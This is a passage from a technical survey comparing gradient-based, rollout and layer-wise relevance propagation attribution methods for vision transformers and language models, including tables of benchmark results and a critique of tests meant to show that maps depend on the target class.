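In attention between text and images, each word has its own row of attention to the image, so Wall and colleagues could make a separate map for each word of a caption. The maps changed considerably with both the word and the layer. A heatmap for a whole caption therefore also depends on the choice of how to combine the words.

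### Later methods that use attention gradients

RFEM-Class, the class-specific version of the filtered rollout by Ayyar and colleagues, also multiplies attention by its class gradient, but without clamping. The filter sets the values it keeps to 1 and the rest to 0. The method then adds up the heads, weighted by their largest values. Multiplying each head's matrices separately pairs head 1 of one layer with head 1 of the next, but the numbering is arbitrary, and a transformer mixes all the heads' outputs after every layer.

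The class information brought the maps closer to where people look. On photographs of buildings, the correlation with recorded gaze rose from 0.450 to 0.489, compared with 0.447 for Transformer Attribution. On scenes with several objects, where mouse movements were used as a substitute for gaze, it rose from 0.603 to 0.676, compared with 0.630 for Transformer Attribution. People may accept a map more easily if it agrees with where they look, but the model may not use the same parts of the image. RFEM-Class was also about six times as fast as Transformer Attribution, at 0.030 seconds per image. But the class information made the maps less stable. On the buildings, a measure of how much small changes to the image alter the map rose from 1.76 to 3.59, still far below Transformer Attribution's 13.5.

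*LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024) goes a step further than Generic Attention Explainability by dropping the attention weights too and using the gradient itself as the map. At each layer, it averages the token vectors, applies the classifier to the average, and computes the gradient of the target class's score with respect to that layer's attention. It discards negative gradients, averages over the heads and over all the tokens that attend, and then averages the layers' maps instead of multiplying matrices. In the dog, cat and grass example, this gives the same maps as Transformer Attribution without its relevance, so it also ranks all three patches correctly for both classes, but the size of a score no longer reflects how much attention the patch received.

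They dropped attention because in large models a few background patches often get very high attention weights whatever the prompt. Multiplying by attention makes these patches show up as bright spots in the map, while the class gradient there is small. They compared the two methods on four sizes of an image model trained with captions. The table shows the area under the accuracy curve when the least important regions are removed first, so higher is better.

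| Model | Generic Attention Explainability: predicted, target | Gain | LeGrad: predicted, target | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 47.91, 49.28 | 1.37 | 50.24, 52.27 | 2.03 |
| ViT-L/14 | 49.69, 50.37 | 0.68 | 53.11, 54.48 | 1.37 |
| ViT-H/14 | 56.55, 56.56 | 0.01 | 60.02, 61.72 | 1.70 |
| ViT-BigG/14 | 57.95, 58.27 | 0.32 | 62.62, 64.67 | 2.05 |

LeGrad scored higher throughout and gained more from being given the correct class. On the two largest models, Generic Attention Explainability gained almost nothing from this, which suggests that its maps there barely depended on the class. If a few patches dominate the attention weights for every class, the gradient is less likely to change the ranking of patches.

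The gap on ViT-B/16 was much larger in a localisation test with thousands of object names, where LeGrad had an overlap score of 48.4 and Generic Attention Explainability had 5.9. Part of this gap may come from the test's thresholding. The test rescales each map to run from 0 to 1 and keeps everything above 0.5, so one very bright background patch can push the whole object below the threshold. Removal tests, which depend only on the order of the scores, showed a difference of a few points. LeGrad was also faster, processing 96 images per second against 21.

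*Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability* (Jo, Jang and Park, 2026) uses Grad-CAM to make rollout class-specific. The method first computes a Grad-CAM map for the class and rescales it to run from 0 to 1. At every layer, it multiplies the attention paid to each token by that token's Grad-CAM score, rescales each row to sum to 1, and continues as in rollout.

They measured class sensitivity by comparing the maps for the model's two highest-scoring classes. Their printed formula, 1 − ρ/2 with ρ the rank correlation, would give 0.5 for identical maps. They report 0 for rollout, so they must have used (1 − ρ)/2. The correlations in the table are calculated from their scores on that assumption. The results are for ViT-B on 800 ImageNet images. Deletion measures the model's confidence as the highest-scoring regions are removed, and insertion measures it as they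 are added.

| Method | Class sensitivity | Implied correlation | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.000 | 1.00 | 0.397 | 0.654 |
| GMAR | 0.000 | 1.00 | 0.396 | 0.653 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.027 | 0.95 | 0.309 | 0.703 |
| LeGrad | 0.146 | 0.71 | 0.242 | 0.754 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.262 | 0.48 | 0.248 | 0.748 |
| Decision-Aware Attention Propagation | 0.259 | 0.48 | 0.249 | 0.755 |

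GMAR, an earlier method by the same three researchers, uses gradients to give each head a single weight before rollout. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, lists it alongside methods that use gradients to obtain class-specific maps. However, GMAR's maps for the two highest-scoring classes were almost identical, so using gradients does not guarantee class-specific maps. Transformer Attribution's maps were also very similar. Some similarity is expected between the two highest-scoring classes, but the maps from Grad-CAM and LeGrad differed more on the same images.

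The new method's class sensitivity comes almost entirely from Grad-CAM, which scores the same without any rollout. When Jo and colleagues used ordinary rollout and multiplied only the final map by the Grad-CAM scores, sensitivity was 0.252, compared with 0.259 for the full method. Compared with Grad-CAM alone, the full method mainly concentrates the scores on fewer patches. On the smallest ViT, its maps changed a great deal with the class, with a sensitivity of 0.386, but they did worse than rollout on deletion and insertion, which measure how well a map finds the regions that mattered to the prediction.

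Grad-CAM clearly beat rollout here but lost badly to it in Chefer and colleagues' ViT tests. The models and images differ, and the two papers may well have used different versions of Grad-CAM. It is hard to tell whether they did, because Jo and colleagues do not name the layer or the kind of feature map when they describe their method.

*Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) presents GradSkip, which gives more weight to heads with strong gradients and concentrated attention. It also uses the gradients to estimate how much of each layer's output came through the skip connection, whereas rollout assumes a fixed share. On 5,000 ImageNet images, GradSkip had a combined insertion and deletion score of 0.45, compared with 0.29 for Transformer Attribution, and used less than a fifth of the computation.

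GradSkip uses the sizes of the gradients but ignores their signs, so its maps for "yes" and "no" would be identical in a classifier with one logit. With many classes the sizes can differ, but a patch that strongly lowers a score still counts as much as one that strongly raises it. Buratti and colleagues did not compare maps for different classes of the same image, so their results don't show how much the maps depend on the target class.

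## Propagation rules that keep the sign and the total

Both methods of Chefer and colleagues discard negative scores, and the remaining scores do not add up to the logit. Other methods avoid both problems by dropping rollout. They pass signed relevance from one chosen output back through every operation to the vectors that enter the first layer, then sum the relevance over each token's vector. If every step conserves relevance, the token scores add up to the logit, apart from the biases' contribution, and a token that lowered the logit gets a negative score.

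### Where a transformer loses relevance

In *XAI for Transformers* (2022), Ali, Schnake and colleagues, including Lior Wolf, looked for the operations that break conservation. They started from gradient times input, which can be rewritten as the general propagation rule that Transformer Attribution uses. The rule conserves relevance in a linear layer without a bias, but not in layer normalisation or attention.

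Layer normalisation subtracts the mean from a set of activations and divides the result by √(Var + ε), where Var is their variance and ε is a tiny constant. Ali and colleagues prove that

total relevance on the inputs = ε / (Var + ε) × total relevance on the outputs.

With a variance of 1 and an ε of one millionth, the sum of gradient times input is almost zero. This sum measures the effect of scaling all the activations together, and layer normalisation cancels such changes, so doubling every activation hardly changes the output. The individual entries can still be large, but their positive and negative values cancel in the sum.

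In attention, each token has two effects on the output y_j = Σ_i p_ij x_i. It supplies the content x_i, and it also helps determine the attention weights p_ij. Gradient times input counts both, so the total on the inputs differs from the total on the outputs. If the tokens' vectors and their scores before softmax both average zero under the attention weights, the difference is

2 Σ_j Cov_j(q_j, x)ᵀ ∂f/∂y_j,

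where q_j holds the scores before softmax, f is the chosen output, and Cov_j is the covariance under the attention weights. The model computes the scores from the same vectors x, so this covariance is unlikely to be zero. Some heads then count for too much in the final map and others for too little.

The remedy is to treat the attention weights and the factor 1/√(Var + ε) as constants, fixed at their values from the forward pass. Attention and layer normalization are then linear for the given input, and the basic LRP rule conserves relevance in them. This can be implemented without special backward rules by marking each quantity as a constant, which takes one command in common software, and computing ordinary gradient times input. The modified network gives the same output as the original but a different gradient.

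In the example with a dog, a cat and grass, this method returns exactly the correct maps. But the example favors the method, because the correct maps there assume fixed attention weights, as the method does.

### Results against Generic Attention Explainability

Ali and colleagues compared their method with the second Chefer method on nine datasets. They started from an empty input, restored the tokens from the highest score to the lowest, and averaged the probability of the correct class over these steps. The table gives the averages for five of the nine datasets, and higher is better. BACE consists of molecules, and the MNIST digits are cut into irregular patches. For both, the model is a transformer for graphs.

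| Method | IMDB reviews | SST-2 reviews | Hateful tweets | BACE | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.738 | 0.713 | 0.659 | 0.653 | 0.358 |
| Generic Attention Explainability | 0.872 | 0.821 | 0.762 | 0.675 | 0.426 |
| Gradient × input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.772 | 0.646 | 0.942 |
| Constant attention weights only | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.797 | 0.645 | 0.942 |
| Constant normalising factor only | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.829 | 0.702 | 0.947 |
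| Both constant | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.838 | 0.707 | 0.948 |

The full method beat Generic Attention Explainability on all nine datasets, and again in a second test that removed the least relevant tokens first. Plain gradient times input also beat Generic Attention Explainability on six of the nine datasets in the first test, so the repairs explain only part of the full method's lead. Most of the improvement over plain gradient times input comes from the normalising factor. Holding only the attention weights constant made the result slightly worse on IMDB and BACE. The comparison did not include Transformer Attribution.

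### What constant attention weights leave out

A token can affect the output without passing on content, for example by drawing attention away from another token. If the attention weights are treated as constants, queries and keys receive no relevance and the map omits this influence. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) restores it with two further rules. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues call the earlier method, which treats the weights as constants, CP-LRP, for conservative propagation.

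The first rule covers matrix products such as O = AV, where A holds the attention weights and V the values. It divides the relevance of each output among the terms A_ji V_ip in the usual way, then gives half of each term's share to each factor:

R(A_ji) = Σ_p A_ji V_ip · R(O_jp) / (2 O_jp + ε).

Equal halves are also the Shapley values here, since the product is zero if either factor is missing. The normalisation in Transformer Attribution gives the same halves for a matrix product, so the important difference lies in the softmax that comes next. For scores x_i and attention weights s_i, the AttnLRP rule is

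R(x_i) = x_i · ( R(s_i) − s_i Σ_j R(s_j) ).

The softmax rule comes from a first-order Taylor expansion around the actual scores. The expansion's constant term belongs to no input and keeps some of the relevance, as a bias would. Achtibat and colleagues defend this loss by noting that softmax returns 1/N for each of N inputs even when all of them are zero, so the scores cannot account for its whole output.

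Suppose [CLS] attends to two patches with scores of 1 each, so both attention weights are 0.5. If the patches' values for the target class are 2 and 0, the logit is 1. Removing the second patch would send all the attention to the first and raise the logit to 2, so the second patch counts against the class even though its value is zero.

CP-LRP gives the first patch a relevance of 1 and the second 0. AttnLRP first assigns 0.5 to the first patch's value and 0.5 to its attention weight. The softmax rule then turns the relevance of the two attention weights, 0.5 and 0, into 0.25 and −0.25 on the attention scores. Half of each score's relevance goes to the patch's key and half to the [CLS] query, where the two contributions cancel. The patches end up with 0.625 and −0.125, so the second now has the right sign, but the total is only 0.5, half of the logit.

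The example also shows a weakness in the softmax rule: adding the same amount to every score can change the attributions, even though the softmax output stays the same. If both scores were 4 instead of 1, the attention weights and the logit would be unchanged, but the second patch would get −0.5. If both were 0, it would get 0.

Strict conservation at this step can do more damage. Transformer Attribution passes relevance through softmax unchanged, so a score close to zero can receive a lot of relevance, and the next rule divides by that score. When Achtibat and colleagues used this softmax rule with the seven-billion-parameter language model LLaMA 2, relevance in one example reached magnitudes of about 10¹⁵, both positive and negative, compared with about 4 for AttnLRP and CP-LRP. They had seen similar instability in preliminary tests of Transformer Attribution and left the method out of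 their experiments.

The next table therefore includes only the second Chefer method. The first three columns show the gap in results between removing the least relevant parts first and removing the most relevant parts first. The last two show the proportion of questions where the highest-scoring token was in the annotated answer. Higher is better in every column.

| Method | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | LLaMA 2, film reviews | LLaMA 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, questions | Flan-T5, questions |
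|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic Attention Explainability | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| CP-LRP | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| CP-LRP with the γ-rule | 6.06 | – | – | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

CP-LRP did worse than Generic Attention Explainability in four of the five columns, so its earlier lead did not hold on these larger models. AttnLRP's largest gain over CP-LRP in the question tests was on Mixtral, which also uses softmax operations to route tokens to different parts of the network. On the ViT, almost all of the gain came from the γ-rule, a different rule for linear layers that Achtibat and colleagues also added to CP-LRP. The new attention rules raised the score only from 6.06 to 6.19. For ordinary ViTs, Achtibat and colleagues recommend skipping the softmax if speed matters.

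### How the class enters

As in other forms of LRP, the class affects the map only through the starting logit and that class's weights in the last layer, and every earlier layer divides relevance the same way for every class. But the weights and the shares of relevance can be negative, so one patch can receive positive relevance for "dog" and negative relevance for "cat", and relevance that reaches a patch by different paths can cancel. The theorem showing that positive-only maps for different classes converge assumes matrices without negative entries, so it does not apply directly. This removes one reason to expect class-insensitive maps, but it does not show that the maps are correct for each class.

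The γ-rule partly brings the problem back. For a neuron with a positive output, it multiplies each positive contribution by 1 + γ before calculating the shares. If the output is negative, it strengthens the negative contributions instead. In the earlier linear example, the basic rule gives the two inputs shares of 2 and −1 for "cat". With γ = 1 the shares are 1.33 and −0.33, and with γ = 10 they are 1.05 and −0.05. As γ grows, the rule approaches the positive-only one. Achtibat and colleagues use the γ-rule on ViTs to reduce noise, and say that γ has to be tuned for each model and dataset. Their removal tests measure how well a method finds what mattered to the prediction, so the γ that scores best might not be the one that separates the classes best.

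Signed scores are useful when the direction of an effect matters. Ali and colleagues explained the difference between the positive and negative outputs of a film-review classifier, then ranked the names in the reviews by relevance. Common Western male names such as "lee" and "barry" pushed the result most strongly towards "positive", while "saddam hussein" and "castro" pushed it towards "negative". The study found no consistent difference between male and female names. A method that discards negative scores would need a separate map for each class to show both the positive and negative effects.

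### Words as classes

In a language model, every vocabulary entry is a class with its own logit. Achtibat and colleagues gave LLaMA 2 a passage about Mount Everest and asked how high the 1922 expedition had climbed. The model wrote that the expedition reached "8,", then produced "3" as the next token. To explain the "3", they propagated relevance backward from its logit. AttnLRP put the most relevance on the correct token in the passage. CP-LRP concentrated relevance on the start-of-text token and also highlighted irrelevant words such as "attracts".

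*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) passes back the target word's weight vector instead of its relevance. At each layer, the method finds the direction in a token's vector that would raise the word's logit, and at the input it takes the dot product of that direction with the token's vector. It divides the effect of attention among values, queries and keys with weights that add up to one. It also uses AttnLRP's approximation for the softmax, so the total is no longer preserved exactly.

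On three datasets with Llama-3.1-8B, the method scored 28.1, 74.8 and 30.2 on a measure that combines the effects of removing and of keeping the top tokens. The best competing scores were 19.6, 72.4 and 11.9, each from a form of raw attention, which is the same for every target word. Finding the important tokens in these tests evidently requires little information about the target. The comparison included no version of LRP.

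A grammatical task can show more directly whether a method finds the evidence for one word over another. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) used about 29,000 sentences in which a model had to choose between a singular and a plural verb. The researchers explained the difference between the two verbs' logits and checked whether either of the two tokens with the highest attribution scores belonged to the verb's subject. They used only sentences that the model got right.

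Besides CP-LRP and AttnLRP, they tested ALTI-Logit. Like CP-LRP, it holds attention weights constant, but it does not trace the contributions of each layer's feed-forward network back to earlier tokens.

| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.867 | 0.885 | 0.690 | 0.614 |
| CP-LRP | 0.688 | 0.560 | 0.738 | 0.823 | 0.690 | 0.747 |
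| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.641 | 0.705 | 0.779 | 0.884 | 0.885 |
| Size of gradient | 0.775 | 0.555 | 0.592 | 0.579 | 0.283 | 0.275 |
| Gradient × input | 0.292 | 0.212 | 0.262 | 0.321 | 0.365 | 0.377 |
| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.241 | 0.241 |

AttnLRP was clearly best on Llama and ALTI-Logit on GPT-2, and Arras and colleagues could not explain why. Sending relevance to the query and key paths therefore does not help in every model, even on the same task. Plain gradient times input was no better than chance on GPT-2 small, whereas CP-LRP, which differs mainly in what it holds constant, found the subject 74% of the time. This gap supports the repairs much more strongly than the earlier results on MNIST did.

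The same paper proves that AttnLRP, too, is gradient times input on a modified network. The modification holds half of each product constant and leaves the softmax unchanged. This implementation ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original AttnLRP software.

### Relevance for positions

A ViT adds a position vector to each patch's content, so a map that counts only the content's share leaves out part of the total. *Revisiting LRP* therefore divides relevance between the two in proportion to their contributions to the sum. Many language models instead encode position by rotating the queries and keys in every layer. For these models, the method assigns half of the relevance on each rotated query and key to the rotation, and collects that half separately for each layer.

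*Revisiting LRP* reports modest gains over AttnLRP on language models. With LLaMA 2 fine-tuned on film reviews, the average score as tokens were restored rose from 0.779 to 0.796. With LLaMA 3 on multiple-choice questions, it rose from 0.365 to 0.377. On DeiT, a version of ViT, the new method did better at all three model sizes tested when the least relevant patches were removed first. The area under the accuracy curve rose from 52.2 to 55.0 on the largest model and from 43.8 to 50.1 on the smallest. Results were mixed when the most relevant patches were removed first, and on the smallest model the new method was worse (3.6 against 2.8, where lower is better).

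### One set of rules for every architecture

LRP has usually needed new code for each new architecture. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, avoid this by writing rules for basic operations such as addition and matrix multiplication. Their method, DynamicLRP, follows the record of operations that deep-learning software already keeps for computing gradients.

That record often lacks the values needed for LRP. For example, the software does not store the values added in a sum, because the sum's gradient does not depend on them. When values are missing, DynamicLRP postpones the calculation, continues towards the input until it finds stored values, recomputes the missing ones from them, and then completes the postponed steps. With rules for 47 types of operation, it covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models for images, text and sound.

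On a ViT, DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46 in a removal test. DynamicLRP was faster, at 9.7 images per second against 6.0, but used more memory. The comparison mainly checks the implementation, because Lee and Millan Arias configured DynamicLRP to imitate AttnLRP, including skipping the softmax. They used a γ of 0.001 in the linear layers, which hardly changes the relevance shares in most cases. They used a γ of 130 in the convolution that turns patches into vectors, but relevance can only move within a patch there. On VGG-16, DynamicLRP scored 1.77 against 1.69 for an established LRP library.

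With two question-answering models, the token with the highest attribution fell within the correct answer 93.7% and 95.1% of the time. This test is probably easy, because the models score each token as a possible start or end of the answer, and skip connections link each token directly to its own score.

### Does conservation make a map more faithful?

DynamicLRP's rule for addition conserves total relevance but can give a term the wrong sign. It divides relevance between the two terms in proportion to their absolute values, so a term that lowered the sum appears to have supported it. Bach and colleagues used the same division in 2015 to show that conservation is not enough. Every skip connection is an addition, so the error can occur many times in a transformer.

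A rule can treat signs properly and conserve the total, yet still give different attributions for the same function. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies AttnLRP's rule, which splits relevance equally between the two factors of a product, to 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, the three inputs receive 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they receive 12, 6 and 6. Both sets of attributions add up to 24, so conservation gives no reason to prefer either.

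To test this on real data, You and colleagues trained a small attention model without softmax to recognise handwritten digits, and computed its matrix products in two equivalent orders. The AttnLRP maps for the two orders had a correlation of 0.79 with each other, but only 0.07 and −0.07 with leave-one-out, which measures how much removing a single input changes the logit.

Ali and colleagues argue for conservation on the grounds that each input should account for a share of the output, with no head over- or under-represented. Their MNIST results suggest that conservation matters less than one might expect. Plain gradient times input gave totals that were almost anticorrelated with the model's output, but its restoration score was 0.942, compared with 0.948 for the conservative method. A test that uses only the ranking of the tokens cannot detect an error in the total unless the error also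 changes the ranking.

*Revisiting LRP* argues for positional relevance on the grounds of conservation, but its final map is not conservative either, because it adds up only the positive parts. The final scores are therefore never negative and cannot show which tokens counted against the class. In an ablation on film reviews, the version that did not collect relevance across layers in this way scored 0.759 instead of 0.796.

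Conservation seems most useful for finding faults in a rule. If the total relevance vanishes in layer normalisation, something has gone wrong, but a correct total is little evidence that the right tokens received the relevance. It also makes sense to account for the part of the output that no input supplied, as Achtibat and colleagues do for softmax, although their rule may not estimate that part well.

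You and colleagues suspect that this softmax rule is a major source of error. They compared the CP-LRP and AttnLRP maps with leave-one-out in BERT models trained on two sets of film reviews. The last two columns give the gap between removing the least relevant tokens first and removing the most relevant tokens first, where higher is better.

| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB | Removal gap, SST | Removal gap, IMDB |
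|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Leave-one-out itself | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

CP-LRP agreed much better with leave-one-out on SST, and skipping the softmax helped most in the middle and later layers. On IMDB, which has longer reviews, the agreement hardly differed. Leave-one-out is a questionable standard, though. If a review contains both "wonderful" and "superb", removing either word alone may change little, even if together they decide the result. On IMDB, leave-one-out had less than half the removal gap of either LRP method, so a map that matched it perfectly would have done worse on that test than either LRP method.

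## Tests of class-specificity and their results

The removal tests used to compare propagation rules usually evaluate a map for only one class per input. A class-agnostic map can do well on them because it has to be right about only that class. To detect class-specificity, a test has to evaluate maps for at least two classes on the same input, and the correct maps for those classes have to differ. Most of the tests in the original paper on Transformer Attribution do not do this.

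### Removing pixels in order of relevance

For their main test, Chefer and colleagues made maps for a ViT on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They masked each image step by step and measured the area under the model's accuracy curve from 10% to 90% masked. The positive test masks the highest-scoring pixels first (a lower area is better), and the negative test masks the lowest-scoring pixels first (a higher area is better). They ran both tests with maps for the predicted class and with maps for the true class.

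| Method | Positive: predicted | Positive: true | Negative: predicted | Negative: true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer Attribution | 17.03 | 16.04 | 54.16 | 55.04 |
| Partial LRP | 19.64 | 19.64 | 50.49 | 50.49 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | – | 53.10 | – |
| Raw attention | 23.99 | – | 45.55 | – |
| Grad-CAM | 34.06 | 33.56 | 41.52 | 42.02 |
| LRP | 41.94 | 41.93 | 43.49 | 43.49 |

Partial LRP uses the relevance on the last attention matrix as its map and does not propagate it to earlier layers. Rollout and raw attention are class-agnostic, so each has only one score per test.

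A good score is little evidence that a method is class-specific. In the negative test, rollout came within 1.06 points of Transformer Attribution and beat Grad-CAM by more than 11, even though Grad-CAM uses the class and rollout does not. The change in a method's score when the true class replaces the predicted class is more informative. Transformer Attribution improved by 0.99 and 0.88 points in the two tests, and Grad-CAM by 0.50 in both. LRP changed by at most 0.01 and partial LRP not at all, which fits the claim that their maps hardly depend on the class.

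However, the two runs differ only on misclassified images, because when the model is right, the predicted class is the true class and both runs use the same map. If the model got a fifth of the images wrong, for example, an overall gain of 0.88 points would mean an average gain of 4.4 points on those images.

A misclassified image can add to the accuracy only if masking leads the model to the right label. In the negative test, masking with a good map for the true class removes evidence for the wrong class earlier and evidence for the true class last, so the model may then classify the image correctly. The gain is therefore evidence of class-specificity. But it covers only pairs of classes that the model confuses, and these often share much of their evidence, so the maps may differ more between less similar classes.

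### Outlining the object

The second test compares each map with the outline of the labelled object in 4,276 ImageNet images from 445 categories. Pixel accuracy and mean intersection over union (mIoU, the overlap of two regions divided by their combined area) require a yes-or-no mask, so Chefer and colleagues kept the pixels that scored above the map's mean. Mean average precision (mAP) uses the scores directly, without a threshold.

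The table also includes three reduced versions of Transformer Attribution. One replaces the gradient with the attention weights, and the other two use a single block instead of combining all blocks. The perturbation scores are for the predicted class.

| Method | Pixel accuracy | mAP | mIoU | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer Attribution | 79.70 | 86.03 | 61.95 | 17.03 | 54.16 |
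| Without gradients | 77.66 | 85.66 | 59.88 | 18.23 | 52.88 |
| Only the block nearest the output | 78.32 | 85.25 | 59.93 | 18.01 | 52.43 |
| Only the second block from the input | 60.30 | 73.63 | 39.06 | 27.33 | 37.42 |
| Partial LRP | 76.31 | 84.67 | 57.94 | 19.64 | 50.49 |
| Rollout | 73.54 | 84.76 | 55.42 | 20.05 | 53.10 |
| Grad-CAM | 64.44 | 71.60 | 40.82 | 34.06 | 41.52 |

Each picture has only one labelled class, so a map that always outlines the main object can score well. Rollout's mAP was only 1.27 points below Transformer Attribution's, but its mIoU was 6.53 points below. mAP depends on the ranking of the pixels, whereas mIoU depends on which pixels score above a threshold set at the mean. Part of the larger gap therefore probably comes from how each method's scores spread around their mean.

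The version without gradients shows that these tests depend little on the class. Removing the gradients probably removes most of the class information, since the relevance seems to be nearly the same for every class. Yet mAP fell by only 0.37 points, and the perturbation scores worsened by 1.20 and 1.28. This version still beat rollout on every test except the negative one.

Chefer and colleagues conclude that the method's advantage comes mostly from combining relevance with gradients. This seems right for these benchmarks, since combining the two in the block nearest the output alone beat partial LRP, raw attention and Grad-CAM, which all use the same block.

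### Two-object pictures and film reviews

These scores depend so little on the class that the 2021 paper's direct evidence of class-specificity came from the two-object pictures mentioned earlier. Transformer Attribution highlighted the correct object each time. Grad-CAM's maps also changed with the class, but Chefer and colleagues found them unconvincing. The other methods gave similar maps for both classes.

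This is the right kind of test, but Chefer and colleagues did not score the maps or explain how they chose the pictures. The examples therefore show that the method can separate two classes, but not how often it does.

Chefer and colleagues also tested the attribution methods on BERT, using film reviews in which people had marked the passages that supported the correct label. For each method, they took the 10 to 80 highest-scoring tokens and computed the F1 score, which combines the share of chosen tokens that people had marked with the share of marked tokens that the method chose. Transformer Attribution had the highest F1 score at every number of tokens tested.

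Chefer and colleagues explain in the supplement that this test favours partial LRP because its maps are not class-specific in practice. The annotators had marked whole sentences, and partial LRP highlights both the positive and the negative words in a sentence. Suppose the annotators mark all of a ten-word sentence that contains three words of praise and two of complaint, and each method highlights five words. With a class-agnostic map, all five could fall in the sentence, for an F1 score of 0.67. A class-specific map for "positive" would highlight the three words of praise, and if its other two words fell outside the marked text, its score would be only 0.40. A class-agnostic map can therefore score well on this test, and may even have an advantage.

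### Pointing games

The pointing game, which Gu and colleagues used to evaluate contrastive LRP, checks whether a map's highest score falls on the target object. If a picture contains non-overlapping objects from three classes, a class-agnostic map's highest score can fall on at most one of them. This limitation does not apply to pictures with one object.

Englebert, Stassin and colleagues ran the pointing game on ImageNet in *Explaining through Transformer Input Sampling*. They excluded images whose bounding box covered more than half the image, which reduced the sample from 5,000 to 2,108. Their method, TIS, runs the model on up to 1,024 subsets, each containing half of the image's patches. A patch's score is the average probability of the target class over the subsets that include it.

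| Method | Hit rate, ViT | Hit rate, DeiT |
|---|---|---|
| TIS | 0.823 | 0.825 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.768 | 0.748 |
| RISE | 0.753 | 0.766 |
| Generic Attention Explainability | 0.727 | 0.654 |
| Rollout | 0.127 | 0.118 |

Both Chefer methods beat rollout by a wide margin in the pointing game, but class information may not be the reason. The pointing game uses only the highest point on the map, so a single background patch with very high attention would make rollout miss. Rollout had located objects fairly well in the segmentation test, which uses the whole map.

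Englebert and colleagues also describe a case in which a map that misses the labelled object could be correct. The dataset labelled a bird as a kite, but the model gave "bald eagle" a probability of 0.998 and "kite" 0.0004. The TIS map for "bald eagle" highlighted the bird, while the map for "kite" highlighted the background. They see this as proof of strong class-specificity.

A simpler explanation is that TIS explains a probability, and probabilities are contrastive. Showing the model the bird makes it more certain of an eagle, which lowers the probability of a kite even if the bird also supports "kite". Removing the softmax allowed the "kite" map to highlight the bird but made the maps less class-specific. A pointing game for the true class would count the contrastive map as a miss.

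Pascal VOC and COCO suit the pointing game better because their pictures often contain several kinds of object. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) used both datasets to test methods on VGG-16, and methods that only mask the input did best, ahead of those that use gradients. *Illuminating Salient Contributions in Neuron Activation with Attribution Equilibrium* (2022) left LRP and two other methods out of its pointing game because they are class-agnostic. That seems a pity, because including them would have shown how well the game detects class-agnostic methods.

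The scoring rules can affect results as much as the maps do. Quantus, a widely used software library, counts a hit if any of the pixels tied for the highest score lies on the object. In a map with one score per patch, hundreds of pixels share the highest score, so coarse maps have many chances to score a hit. *Playing the network backward* (2026) instead drew one of the tied pixels at random, which removed most of the advantage of two methods that score whole regions. When it averaged all maps over the same 16-by-16-pixel squares, the gaps between the leading methods' results narrowed. On a ViT, AttnLRP and another version of LRP performed best.

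Bounding boxes can also make a map seem more precise than it is. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, compared 13 methods on eight image models. Grad-CAM and a closely related method scored best with boxes on most models, but exact object outlines showed that their maps were much less precise than those scores suggested. Rollout gave stable maps but located objects poorly. The benchmark did not include the Chefer methods.

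### Grids of different images

A grid joins several photographs from different classes into one image, so the location of each class is known. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, describe the grid pointing game, which explains each class in turn and measures the share of positive scores in the right cell:

L_i = (positive score in cell i) / (positive score in the whole grid).

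A perfect map scores 1, while a map spread evenly over an n-by-n grid scores 1/n². A class-agnostic map can't score above 1/n² on average. Suppose it puts 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of its positive score in the four cells of a 2-by-2 grid. Those are also its scores for the four classes, and they add up to 100%, so their average is 25%. This is the only test described here in which no class-agnostic map can average better than chance.

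Rao and colleagues ran the test on two convolutional networks, VGG-11 and ResNet-18, using only photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence. When they traced the score back to the pixels, gradient methods put positive scores outside the right cell almost as often as inside it. Blurring the maps helped considerably on VGG-11. Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients over a series of images from a blank one to the original, did better than Grad-CAM when the blur was wide enough.

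At least on VGG-11, gradient-based maps contain information about the class, but noise hides it in individual pixels. Blurring did not help gradient times input on ResNet-18. Rao and colleagues attribute this to batch normalisation, a rescaling step that changes the signs of the activations.

They also compared methods at the same layer. Grad-CAM usually explains only what happens after the last convolutional layer, which is much easier than explaining the whole network. When they applied gradient times input and Integrated Gradients at that layer too, these methods located the cells about as well as Grad-CAM.

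A low grid score may result from the network's behavior rather than a fault in the attribution method. In one grid, two breeds of dog occupied opposite corners, and the features of one dog affected the score for the other. A correct map should show this, but the test would count it as an error. Rao and colleagues therefore designed a stricter version, DiFull, which processes each cell separately and gives it its own classification layer, so that no other cell can affect the score. When they also put the same class in two corners, Grad-CAM highlighted both, although only one had affected the score being explained.

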